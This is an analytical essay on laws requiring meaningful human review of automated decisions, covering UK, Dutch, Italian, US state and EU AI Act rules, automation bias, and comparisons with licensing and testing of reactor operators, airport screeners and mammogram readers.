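The UK has made solely automated decisions easier to take. Organisations generally no longer need consent, a contract or a special law, though strict conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, an organisation must inform people, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. A British company therefore gains less than a European one from adding a nominal reviewer, because it avoids only these safeguards, not a prohibition.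 Avoiding them may still be reason enough for an employer with ten thousand applicants to add one.

Parliament did not define "meaningful" in Article 22A. The regulator, the ICO, tries to do so in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The guidance was still a draft in June.

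The ICO expects a reviewer to assess the decision while the outcome can still change, and to have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. These expectations apply to each decision separately, so if an office checks only one flag in twenty, the other nineteen remain solely automated. The ICO also wants a record of what the reviewer did.

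Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count as human involvement, because it happens before there is a decision to influence. But the ICO says that a system makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a simple rule that a person has set, and gives the example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards.

These two statements are hard to reconcile in borderline cases. In Michigan, a person decided that an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud, and the software applied that rule to thousands of people. An agency could argue that the rule's author made the decision, as Cigna argued that its claims program was not an algorithm. The ICO would probably reply that a finding of fraud, unlike the choice of payment cards, involves evaluating someone's personal information. But many benefit rules fall somewhere between the fraud and payment card examples.

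For police and other law enforcement bodies, the *Data Protection Act 2018* now contains the same definition. Under both sets of rules, ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. However, the police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. This review then replaces the suspect's own chance to object. Secrecy may be necessary in such cases, but it keeps the decision from the person most likely to notice a mistake.

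### The Dutch guidance

In March 2025 the Dutch authority published a more detailed consultation draft on what reviewers need, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The authority concedes that nobody has fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. The draft divides the subject into the human, the technology, the process and the governance around them. It covers authority and training, but also workload, the order in which the screen presents information, and whether the job has become routine. The authority stresses that this is not a checklist, because not every point fits every process.

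The draft and the ICO's guidance use almost the same example but differ in what the reviewer does. In the ICO's version, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews that data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. In the Dutch draft, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee who clocked in late, and the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment.

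The British example doesn't require the manager to check for appointments as well, and the ICO's criterion refers to the data on which the decision was based. The Dutch authority wants reviewers to be able to consider relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have, and to contact the person if necessary. It warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if they can't do this. The Dutch approach is much closer to what a benefits claimant needs, because a caseworker who only rereads the software's data will often repeat its mistake.

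The authority also recognises that a reviewer with full power to decide may find that power hard to use. In another of its examples, a recruiter who has interviewed an applicant doubts the applicant's leadership skills, but an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 based on the cover letter. The recruiter may start to doubt their own impression because the algorithm has produced a number. The organisation can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the algorithm, as when an intermediary handling insurance claims tells its reviewers not to find for policyholders too often.

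The final guidance followed on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override, training, and ongoing monitoring that includes override rates.

### Italy, California and Colorado

Italy has a stricter rule for employment. Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, in force since 23 October, forbids employers from basing final decisions on hiring, contract changes, dismissal, discipline or performance solely on automated processing. Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) reports that such decisions require "effective and independent human decision-making", and that employees cannot waive this requirement.

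Unusually, the penalty for breaking the rule is that the employer's decision is void, so an unlawfully dismissed worker was never validly dismissed. A worker who wants the job back may have a stronger motive to sue than someone who could obtain only an explanation. Employees can also ask for the reasons for a decision, including how far the AI contributed. This right applies even when a person made the decision, so an Italian employer cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer. The right is close to what Metikoš had wanted from the court in Amsterdam.

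But the decree excludes the selection of candidates, even when an applicant is rejected at that stage. In Britain, the ICO found managers at this same stage glancing at candidates with red scores and rejecting them. Italian applicants are still protected by Article 22, but not by the decree's stricter rules.

Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) compares rules in two American states that take effect on 1 January 2027. California's rules apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. To qualify as human involvement, a reviewer must understand and evaluate the output, consider relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A qualifying reviewer can take the decision outside the rules, which creates much the same incentive as Article 22. A company can also avoid some of its duty to let consumers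 opt out by offering a qualifying human appeal.

Colorado's law, signed in May 2026, covers technology that "materially" influences an important decision, so a company cannot avoid it just by having a person decide. After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role in plain language. Consumers can ask for meaningful human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That condition could leave consumers with little right to review in complicated cases, which tend to be expensive to review. A federal court order currently bars Colorado's attorney general from acting on violations that occur before the court rules on a request for an injunction or within two weeks after the ruling.

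EU law on platform work offers another way to remove the incentive. Kaamel notes that a 2024 directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A platform such as Uber will then be unable to use a driver's contract to justify letting software close the account, but someone will still have to decide whether the human being did more than click a button.

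### The proposal to amend Article 22

Article 22 itself may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to PPC Land, the package would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also make clear that they may automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

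On a strict reading of the exception for contracts, an automated loan decision isn't "necessary" for a contract if a bank employee could make it, and an employee nearly always could. The Commission's text would remove this obstacle.

Governments in the Council of the EU, which has to agree on the text with the European Parliament, wanted a smaller change. The Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), dated 17 April, describes a compromise that would keep the prohibition and its limited exceptions but move the clarification about contracts to a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law. The amendment was still a proposal when PPC Land described it in August 2026.

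Neither version defines meaningful involvement. Both would make it easier for a company such as a bank to lawfully let its software decide without a reviewer, which would weaken the incentive to hire one for show. But customers would then have to request human review afterwards, and a survey by the Dutch authority, also cited by PPC Land, found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had that right.

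### What counts as evidence

The rules and rulings differ in what they treat as proof of a real human role, and in what follows when there is none.

| Rule or ruling | Evidence of a human role | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2018) | Authority, competence, use of all relevant data, influence on the result | Article 22 applies |
| Uber drivers, Amsterdam (2023) | Contact with the driver, and an account of how staff influenced the decision | The company must explain the decision |
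| SCHUFA (2023) | How strongly the lender relies on the score | The score itself counts as the decision |
| Dutch guidance (2025) | Timing, workload, authority, training, screen design, override rates | Article 22 applies |
| UK draft guidance (2026) | Timing, discretion, training, data considered and a record, for every decision | The safeguards apply |
| Dutch fine on Uber (2026) | Any human assessment before the account closes | A fine |
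| Italian decree (2026) | An effective and independent human decision | The decision is void |
| California (from 2027) | Understanding of the output, use of relevant information, authority | The rules on automated decisions apply |

Colorado is missing from the table because its law applies whether or not a person took part.

Most of this evidence concerns the conditions under which reviewers work. The Amsterdam court and the Court of Justice came closer to examining results, because they considered whether people had changed anything. But changing a decision doesn't necessarily improve it. Suppose the Kraków team had produced records showing that it spoke to every driver the software accused and cleared 30 out of every 100. Those records would have been excellent evidence that the team influenced decisions, even if the drivers it cleared were the guilty ones.

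None of these tests requires anyone to establish whether the reviewer was right. The Dutch guidance comes nearest because it calls for monitoring, but the measure it names, the override rate, is a poor guide to accuracy. The ICO's draft encourages organisations to check for quality problems, though mainly in their systems. The EDPS counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves decisions, but this definition comes from a discussion paper, and no court in these cases applied it.

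Leaving accuracy out of the definition makes legal sense. A driver who loses an account needs to know at once whether Article 22 applies. If that depended on whether the reviewers were usually right, nobody could tell until someone had reinvestigated many other drivers. It would also be strange for a decision to stop counting as automated when it turned out to be correct, because the prohibition partly protects people from being judged by a machine alone, whether or not the machine is right.

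The European test has included "competence" since 2018, and regulators could make more use of that requirement than they have. Organisations usually demonstrate competence with training records. But the physicians who had taken 20 hours of AI training still made worse diagnoses when the advice contained planted errors, so a training certificate is weak evidence that someone can tell good advice from bad. A regulator investigating a benefits office could also ask for its caseworkers' results on planted test cases. These would measure the caseworkers' general ability in advance, so no one would have to find out whether the decision about a particular claimant was right before settling its legal status.

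## What the law requires of those who build and use the systems

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, courts examine whether a person took a real part in a decision after it has been made. The EU's AI Act applies earlier, placing duties on the company that builds an AI system (the *provider*) and the organisation that uses it under its own authority (the *deployer*). In the benefits office, the software supplier is normally the provider and the office is the deployer. The office would be both if it developed the software itself. It could also become a provider by giving someone else's software a new purpose, such as by using a general chatbot to decide which claims look fraudulent.

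The Act's rules on human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses that affect decisions about people, in areas such as education, hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

### What the provider must make possible

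Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, lists five things the provider must enable the reviewer to do. The examples are from the imaginary benefits office.

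| The reviewer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions | The caseworker knows that the software confuses people with similar names |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The caseworker knows that people tend to confirm flags without checking |
| Interpret the output correctly | The caseworker knows whether "0.83" is a probability of fraud or only a ranking |
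| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The caseworker can clear a flag, or ignore the software and judge from the file |
| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state | The caseworker can halt the suspensions without also halting the payments |

The provider has to do this only "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build the safeguards into the software, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Its instructions for use must include a description of these measures and the system's level of accuracy.

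Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the supplier's instructions, which could make those instructions powerful. If a supplier wrote that a caseworker needs at least ten minutes for each flag, an office that allowed only two minutes would be in breach. But the office is buying the software largely to save time, so a supplier that wrote this would lose sales to one that did not.

Some providers may also not know enough about their own systems to explain them. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on the case of a company that builds hiring software on another company's language model. The software builder must comply with the high-risk rules but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. The employer who buys the software then struggles to oversee it. For example, if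 the software builder never found out that the model marks down career breaks, a recruiter cannot learn this from the instructions.

Other critics think the list expects too much of the reviewer. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that Article 14 presumes people with an almost superhuman capacity to monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop. This is a little unfair, because the article obliges the provider to make these things possible and doesn't assume that everyone will do them well. But the experiments on automation bias support their worry, since people who had every opportunity to check an automated aid often didn't.

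### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Both reviewers have to confirm a match, so either can block a false one. The second reviewer adds less protection if both are looking at the same blurred photograph. Two reviewers also block more correct matches than one would, but that seems acceptable if the alternative is to detain the wrong person.

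The system's logs must record who verified each match, so an inspector can check that two people did. The Act's logging rules do not specifically require other high-risk systems to record who the reviewer was.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A second look would be most valuable in these areas, because a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Police still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. However, one officer's confirmation might be enough to meet that requirement, and the Act sets no standard for how careful the confirmation has to be.

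### What the deployer must provide

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Poland's employment offices would have struggled to meet each of these requirements.

Some of the four words are easier to check than others. An inspector can read an instruction that forbids overrides and can ask for training records. "Support" would be the most useful word in the sentence if it included enough time for each file, which it might, but the article does not define it. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's measures, so an office with a backlog could argue that this freedom covers its caseload.

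Deployers also have to monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They have to describe their human oversight in that assessment and notify the supervisory authority of the results. This forces an office to write down who will check what, although it can easily describe a good procedure without following it.

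All these duties fall on organisations. Articles 14 and 26 place none on the reviewer, so a caseworker who confirms every flag without reading it breaks neither article. The office may have broken Article 26 by choosing someone unsuitable, and it can discipline the caseworker under ordinary employment law. A self-employed recruiter who uses a high-risk system would have duties, but as a deployer rather than as a reviewer. The Act does not require reviewers of algorithmic decisions to pass an examination or hold a licence, and it sets no penalty for reviewing badly.

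### A later start and a softer duty to train

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

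A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a hiring system before the start date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore buy such a system in 2029 with none of the oversight features that Article 14 describes.

The same regulation weakened Article 4, which covers "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems and is already in force. It used to require them to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they need only take measures to support its development, and they do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the European Union, the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a burden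 on smaller companies in particular.

The change matters less for reviewers than it seems, because Article 26(2) still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, and the softer Article 4 doesn't excuse an employer from that duty. But until December 2027, Article 4 is the only one of the three that applies to an Annex III system, so an office that gives its caseworkers a one-hour online course probably meets the Act's current requirements, even if they learn nothing from it.

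### A bias written into law

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14, which names automation bias, is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other bias, though reviewers have others, including the opposite tendency to distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. The term has been in the text since the Commission's first draft in April 2021, and Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain the choice.

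Their main objection is that the duty to enable awareness of the bias is misplaced, because it falls on the provider while the bias occurs in the deployer's office. Research links the bias to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability and the social environment, as well as to screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but not how many flags a caseworker has to clear in an afternoon.

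Laux and Ruschemeier try to close this gap by interpretation. They argue that if the legislators thought automation bias important enough to name, "competence, training and support" in Article 26(2) should include awareness of it, to the extent that the deployer controls its causes. This reading is plausible, and they claim no more than that. A deployer's lawyer would reply that the legislators left the bias out of Article 26 despite naming it in another article.

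Providers might also do only the minimum, treating the duty as one to inform and putting a sentence about automation bias on the login page. The flight simulator experiments suggest that this would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier want Article 14 read as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. Many of these measures, such as smaller caseloads, would help even reviewers who don't know about the bias.

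A provider could also make reviewers too distrustful of the software. Since the article mentions only over-reliance, the safest design for the provider may be one that encourages reviewers to disagree with the software. If reviewers then overturned correct outputs, the harm would fall on the deployer and some of the people whose cases they decided, not on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have preferred this kind of mistake because it at least leaves the decision to a human. That preference is defensible, but it can still harm people, such as a job applicant whom the software correctly recommended and a suspicious recruiter turned down.

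### How anyone would prove it

Enforcement is harder still because awareness is a state of mind. Criminal courts regularly establish states of mind, but they usually have a motive or a course of conduct as evidence. If an inspector asks caseworkers whether they are aware of automation bias, anyone who has read about it on the login page will say yes.

Automation bias could itself be treated as evidence that the provider or deployer had failed, but it is hard to prove from the single decision that a legal case often concerns. The caseworker might have made the same mistake without the software. Proof would take many decisions, ideally including some that the caseworker made without seeing the software's answer. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually be too expensive. They expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who would examine the instructions,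 working conditions and time stamps. Time stamps can be powerful evidence when they show a second per case, as was alleged against Cigna, but they are much weaker evidence against a reviewer who took five minutes and still followed the software.

In some cases nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example in which a software provider defines fair treatment as selecting every group at a rate at least 80 percent of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the software fails the provider's own test. Yet selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and a recruiter could reasonably conclude that such a small difference doesn't show bias. EU discrimination law doesn't set a fixed percentage, because courts have mostly judged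 by context. It is therefore unclear whether a recruiter who accepts the software's list has made an error, let alone a biased one.

This objection is strongest for fairness and for court judgments, where one legal procedure can be checked only against another. It is weaker for many decisions in a benefits office. Whether a claimant earned wages in March, for example, is a question of fact, and an office can plant test files for which it already knows the answer. Laux and Ruschemeier leave open whether standardised tests for automation bias will ever be good enough for a court. For factual errors like this, the obstacle to testing seems to be its cost more than any objection in principle.

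The duty also doesn't cover every system that could produce the bias. A provider may decide for itself that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, for instance because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. The provider must document its reasoning and show it to authorities on request, but no authority approves it beforehand. Article 14 would not apply to such a system, even though a reviewer may still defer to it.

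### Does "effectively" mean that oversight has to work?

Article 14 requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this makes effectiveness the legal standard, because the word would be meaningless if nobody had to find out whether a measure worked. On their reading, a provider has not done its duty just by putting a warning on the screen, regardless of what the caseworker then does.

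However, much of the wording does not require that oversight be effective in practice. The system must be designed so that people "can" oversee it effectively, and oversight "shall aim" to reduce risks. The provider must see that reviewers "are enabled" to do the five things in the list, but only as far as is proportionate. The legislators used different wording when they wanted a result from the software. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must declare that level in the instructions. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 contains a similar requirement for reviewers.

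The 2026 changes can support either side. The legislators worried that Article 4 might oblige employers to guarantee a level of knowledge, and added a sentence to rule this out. They added no such sentence to Articles 14 and 26(2), so a claimant's lawyer could argue that those articles require more than an attempt.

The most convincing reading of Article 14 is probably an intermediate one, in which "effectively" sets a standard of result for the design but does not require the supplier to promise that every reviewer will catch every error. Similarly, a car must have brakes that can stop it within a certain distance, which an inspector can test, but the manufacturer does not promise that every driver will brake in time. Suppose a supplier gives 40 trained testers 50 flags each, five of them wrong, so that there are 200 errors to find. Finding 150 would be good evidence that people can effectively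 oversee the software, while finding only 10 would make that hard to maintain. A supplier that had never run any such test would have difficulty showing that it met the standard.

On this reading, Article 14 still does not guarantee the claimant an effective reviewer. An office could give its caseworkers the software that testers used to find 150 errors, but allow them only ten seconds for each flag, and they could find almost none. Whether the office had broken the law would depend on Article 26(2), which lists what the reviewer must have but does not mention results. No court can settle these questions for Annex III systems until the articles apply.

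### The draft standard on oversight

Technical standards could make "effectively" more precise. Under the Act, a provider that follows a *harmonised standard* is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete, testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why its form of oversight was the best possible.

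The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards at the Commission's request, and a table in the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) matches them to the articles of the Act. The standard on quality management systems was adopted on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The standard on human oversight is still a draft, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute published on 7 August 2026 and took public comments on until 7 October. To fill the gap, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide, *Human oversight guideline*, which refers to an earlier draft that covered oversight together with logging and transparency.

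The contents list of DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is more ambitious than Article 14. It has sections on awareness of automation bias, testing for that bias, overload, how quickly a person has to react, and reviewing who has been given the task. The section on testing is notable because Laux and Ruschemeier had suggested that testing might be the "gold standard" but doubted that standards bodies would prescribe anything so expensive for every high-risk system.

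How much this helps will depend on who has to be tested, how often, and what counts as passing. Testing the screen with volunteers before the product is sold would catch bad designs, but it would not show how well a particular office's caseworkers review decisions two years later. The draft is likely to be better at catching bad designs, because BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft's only heading about reviewers' competency is in the part on remote biometric identification, where the Act already requires two reviewers.

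### Protecting the reviewer who disagrees

A caseworker who has formal authority to override a system may still expect to be penalised for using it. Article 10 of the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive, which also stops platforms from letting software close a worker's account, prohibits such penalties. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority they need, including authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise these staff for doing their job. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how individual decisions made with these systems affect their workers.

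The AI Act has no such protection. A manager who forbids overrides would probably breach Article 26(2), because the reviewer would lack authority. It is harder to catch a manager who allows overrides but gives the worst appraisals to whoever overrides most. The directive covers that manager too, if the reviewer can prove that the appraisal was connected to the overrides. The AI Act lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, so a government might be able to protect reviewers in other industries.

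The directive protects reviewers from punishment, but it does not remove the incentive to agree with the system when agreeing is quicker. A platform could still ask its staff to explain overrides but not acceptances, as the UK Home Office reportedly does. The directive also protects reviewers whose overrides are mostly wrong as much as those whose overrides are mostly right, unless the employer can show that it acted because of the mistakes.

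Reviewers generally cannot rely on Article 10 against a private platform until their country passes a law to implement the directive, even if the deadline for doing so has passed. Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) gives that deadline as 2 December 2026. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had not published a draft as of 28 September. Three days earlier, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, had asked the federal government for a bill. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, written before the deadline, reports that Hungary had taken no steps.

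### Which conditions of reliability the texts reach

The investigations into nominal review found people who lacked information, authority, skill, time or an incentive to disagree. The two laws cover these unevenly.

| What the reviewer needs | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Required in some detail, from the provider | Not spelled out |
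| Authority | Required | Required, with express mention of overrides |
| Skill | Competence and training required, but no test | The same |
| Time | Only if "support" includes it | Enough staff required |
| Freedom to disagree | No protection from the employer | Protection from dismissal, discipline and other penalties |

The AI Act's strongest requirements concern reviewers' information and authority. They would have helped the Dutch officials who saw only "high risk" and the Michigan employees who had to apply the software's rules. The Act is weaker on reviewers' time and incentives, which are probably why recruiters only glance at candidates with low scores.

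Neither law requires anyone to count the errors that reviewers catch or the correct outputs that they wrongly change. Neither specifically requires anyone to tell reviewers which of their decisions were wrong. The AI Act requires the supplier to declare how accurate the software is on its own, but nobody has to declare how many decisions are wrong after the caseworker's review, even if the review has added errors.

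## Whether law can secure reliable reviewers without regulating them individually

A legislature that wanted to know how many errors remain after a caseworker has checked the software's output, and to keep that number low, would have to decide whom to make responsible for it. The caseworker is the obvious candidate, but "regulating reviewers individually" can mean at least three things:

- *Personal duties.* The law tells reviewers how to work and penalises those who disobey, for example by fining a caseworker who confirms a flag without opening the file.
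- *Licences.* Nobody may review decisions until an outside body has examined them and found them fit to do so.
- *Employer duties.* The law tells organisations whom they may use as reviewers, how to test them, and what to do about those who perform badly.

When the law places duties on employers, a caseworker may never hear from the regulator, but the office still has to know how well its caseworkers perform. Law can probably secure reliable reviewers without penalising them personally and, in most fields, without licensing them. It is much harder to see how law could do so without requiring some organisation to find out what its reviewers get right and wrong.

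### Reactor operators

Anyone who works the controls of an American nuclear power plant must hold a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987) sets out how to get and keep one. Applicants must pass a written examination and an operating test, and must already have performed at least five significant control operations that affect a reactor's power, in the plant or on a simulator. The licence covers only the plant for which the NRC issued it, and it expires after six years or when the operator leaves the job.

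Operators also have to stay in practice. Anyone who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators take another operating test every year. The standard training programme covers emergencies such as a loss of coolant and, every two years, the malfunction of an automatic control system.

That last exercise comes closest to reviewing an algorithm, because operators have to deal with automation that has failed. A real failure might not happen for years, so the plant can create one on the simulator, much as a benefits office could test reviewers with a wrongly flagged file.

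The reactor rules place duties on operators personally as well as on their employers. Operators may not drink alcohol in a plant's protected area, for example, and the NRC can suspend or revoke their licences.

Even so, the employer now does most of the testing. Operators once had to pass an examination and an operating test conducted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) during each six-year licence. The NRC (1994) dropped this requirement, and it now approves and inspects each plant's own testing programme and can ask for copies of the tests.

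A licence like the reactor licence would suit few reviewers of algorithms. A caseworker's licence would have to cover one office and one version of its software, so it would differ little from a test by the employer. A general licence would be more practical, but it would be weak evidence that the holder could spot a particular system's errors. Doctors already have general licences, and planted errors in an AI's advice still lowered their diagnostic scores.

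Unlike a test by the employer, a licence gives reviewers a reason to refuse a manager's improper order, because they can say that they could lose the licence for bad work. This might have helped Poland's employment advisers, whose managers sometimes forbade overrides. But a law that protects reviewers from dismissal, as the EU's Platform Work Directive does, could provide much of the same support at a lower cost.

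### Airport screeners and planted threats

The U.S. Code requires the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that employs American airport screeners, to train and test them, but screeners do not need a licence from an outside body. New screeners must complete 40 hours of classroom teaching or an equivalent programme, complete 60 hours of on-the-job training, and pass an examination. The agency must then evaluate every screener once a year and test them at work. Screeners who fail a test may not perform the tested task again until they complete further training, and those without a satisfactory record cannot keep the job.

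The Code of Federal Regulations has very similar rules for airline screening, but imposes them on the airline. If someone fails a test of a screening task, the airline may not use them for that task until they have retrained. A legislature could write almost the same rule for an office that uses fraud software.

Screening also provides the best-developed example of planted test cases. X-ray machines with *threat image projection* insert artificial but realistic images of threats during ordinary baggage screening. Screeners get a message when they fail to react to a planted threat in time, when they spot one, and when they raise an alarm although the machine planted nothing. This feedback means the planted images train screeners as well as test them.

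Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results before judging an individual screener, and using a large library of images. With a small library, screeners could learn to recognise the pictures without getting better at finding weapons.

Reports on screeners include both their hit rates and how often they raise an alarm when there is no planted threat, according to *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from CASRA, which makes software for analysing these results. The two rates correspond roughly to a reviewer's detection rate and false override rate. The newsletter also quotes an EU rule that screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. No comparable rule limits how long a caseworker may spend clearing flags.

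The European Commission's 2015 aviation security rules allow software to clear simple X-ray images without showing them to a screener, but forbid it to clear images that contain planted threats. Without this exception, the software could filter out the test images, and the airport would no longer know whether its screeners were paying attention. Better software will create the same problem elsewhere. A benefits office that let software dismiss the easy flags, for example, would need a similar exception for its planted files.

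### Readers of mammograms

American law regulates breast screening mainly through the facilities that perform it. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, under the Mammography Quality Standards Act inspectors visit every facility once a year and an accreditation body evaluates mammograms from each one. Each facility must also keep records showing that its doctors are qualified.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* requires a doctor who reads mammograms to have a state medical licence, either specialist certification or three months of training, and 60 hours of education in mammography. The doctor must normally also have read 240 examinations under supervision within six months, and must then read at least 960 every two years. Anyone who falls behind must catch up under supervision before reading alone again.

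These requirements concern experience, but the facility also has to examine results. At least once a year it must calculate three figures, for each doctor and for all of them together:

- the percentage of women with a positive mammogram who turn out to have breast cancer within a year
- the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened
- the percentage of screening mammograms after which the doctor asks for more images

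The three figures work as checks on each other. A doctor could find more cancers by calling back every woman with the slightest shadow, but the third figure would then rise and the first would probably fall. One doctor at the facility reviews the audit and tells each of the others their own results and the combined results. The rule sets no pass mark or automatic penalty.

A pass mark for individual doctors would be hard to justify, because a doctor can see so few cancers in a year. The minimum is about 480 examinations a year. If cancer were as common as in the standard group of the Swedish screening trial, about three of those women would have it. A doctor who missed one of the three might have been careless or unlucky, and it would take more than 20 years at that volume to estimate the doctor's detection rate to within ten percentage points.

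The three figures also leave out the cancers a doctor missed. If a facility later learns that a woman it examined has breast cancer, it must review her earlier mammograms, but it may never learn of a diagnosis made elsewhere. A benefits office would likewise miss errors if it counted only those that claimants appealed.

| | Reactor operators | Airport screeners | Readers of mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
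| Who lets the person work | The NRC, through a licence | The TSA or the airline | The state, through a medical licence, and the facility |
| How the law keeps them in practice | Minimum shifts each quarter | Recurrent training | 960 examinations every two years |
| How someone measures performance | Yearly operating test | Yearly evaluation and tests at work | Yearly audit of real results |
| What follows a poor result | Possibly more training before returning to work | No work on that task until retrained | Whatever follow-up the facility chooses |

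Rules like these do not guarantee good performance. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the law had required yearly evaluations and tests since 2001. In 2018 Congress also required recurrent training to address weaknesses found in covert tests. The screeners' results were discouraging, but they show the value of testing, because the failures would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Michigan's unemployment agency had no such warning from tests of its fraud examiners.

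### Regulating the work around the person

A law can also make reviewers more reliable by changing what they have to work with. Crootof and colleagues think that legislators focus too much on the person and should regulate the whole combination of people, machines and workplace. They find three models in American safety law, which differ mainly in how much detail the regulator prescribes.

Railroad rules are the most detailed. Companies that design systems for stopping trains automatically must keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, so that the operator does not lose track of events or rely too heavily on the machine. The system must warn operators early enough for them to act, and explain what it has done and why. Its messages may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also write down what they assume about human performance, so that they can compare those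 assumptions with experience. Under such a rule, a supplier of fraud software might have to state that it expects caseworkers to catch 80 percent of wrong flags, and an inspector could then ask how many they caught.

Nuclear law leaves more of the detail to guidelines. Since the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, certain companies that want to build a reactor have had to present a control room design based on current research into how people work with machines. The NRC's guidelines on this run to 563 pages. Manufacturers of some medical devices must test whether the intended users can use the device effectively. The FDA's advice on how to test this is more general, presumably because hospitals and homes vary more than control rooms.

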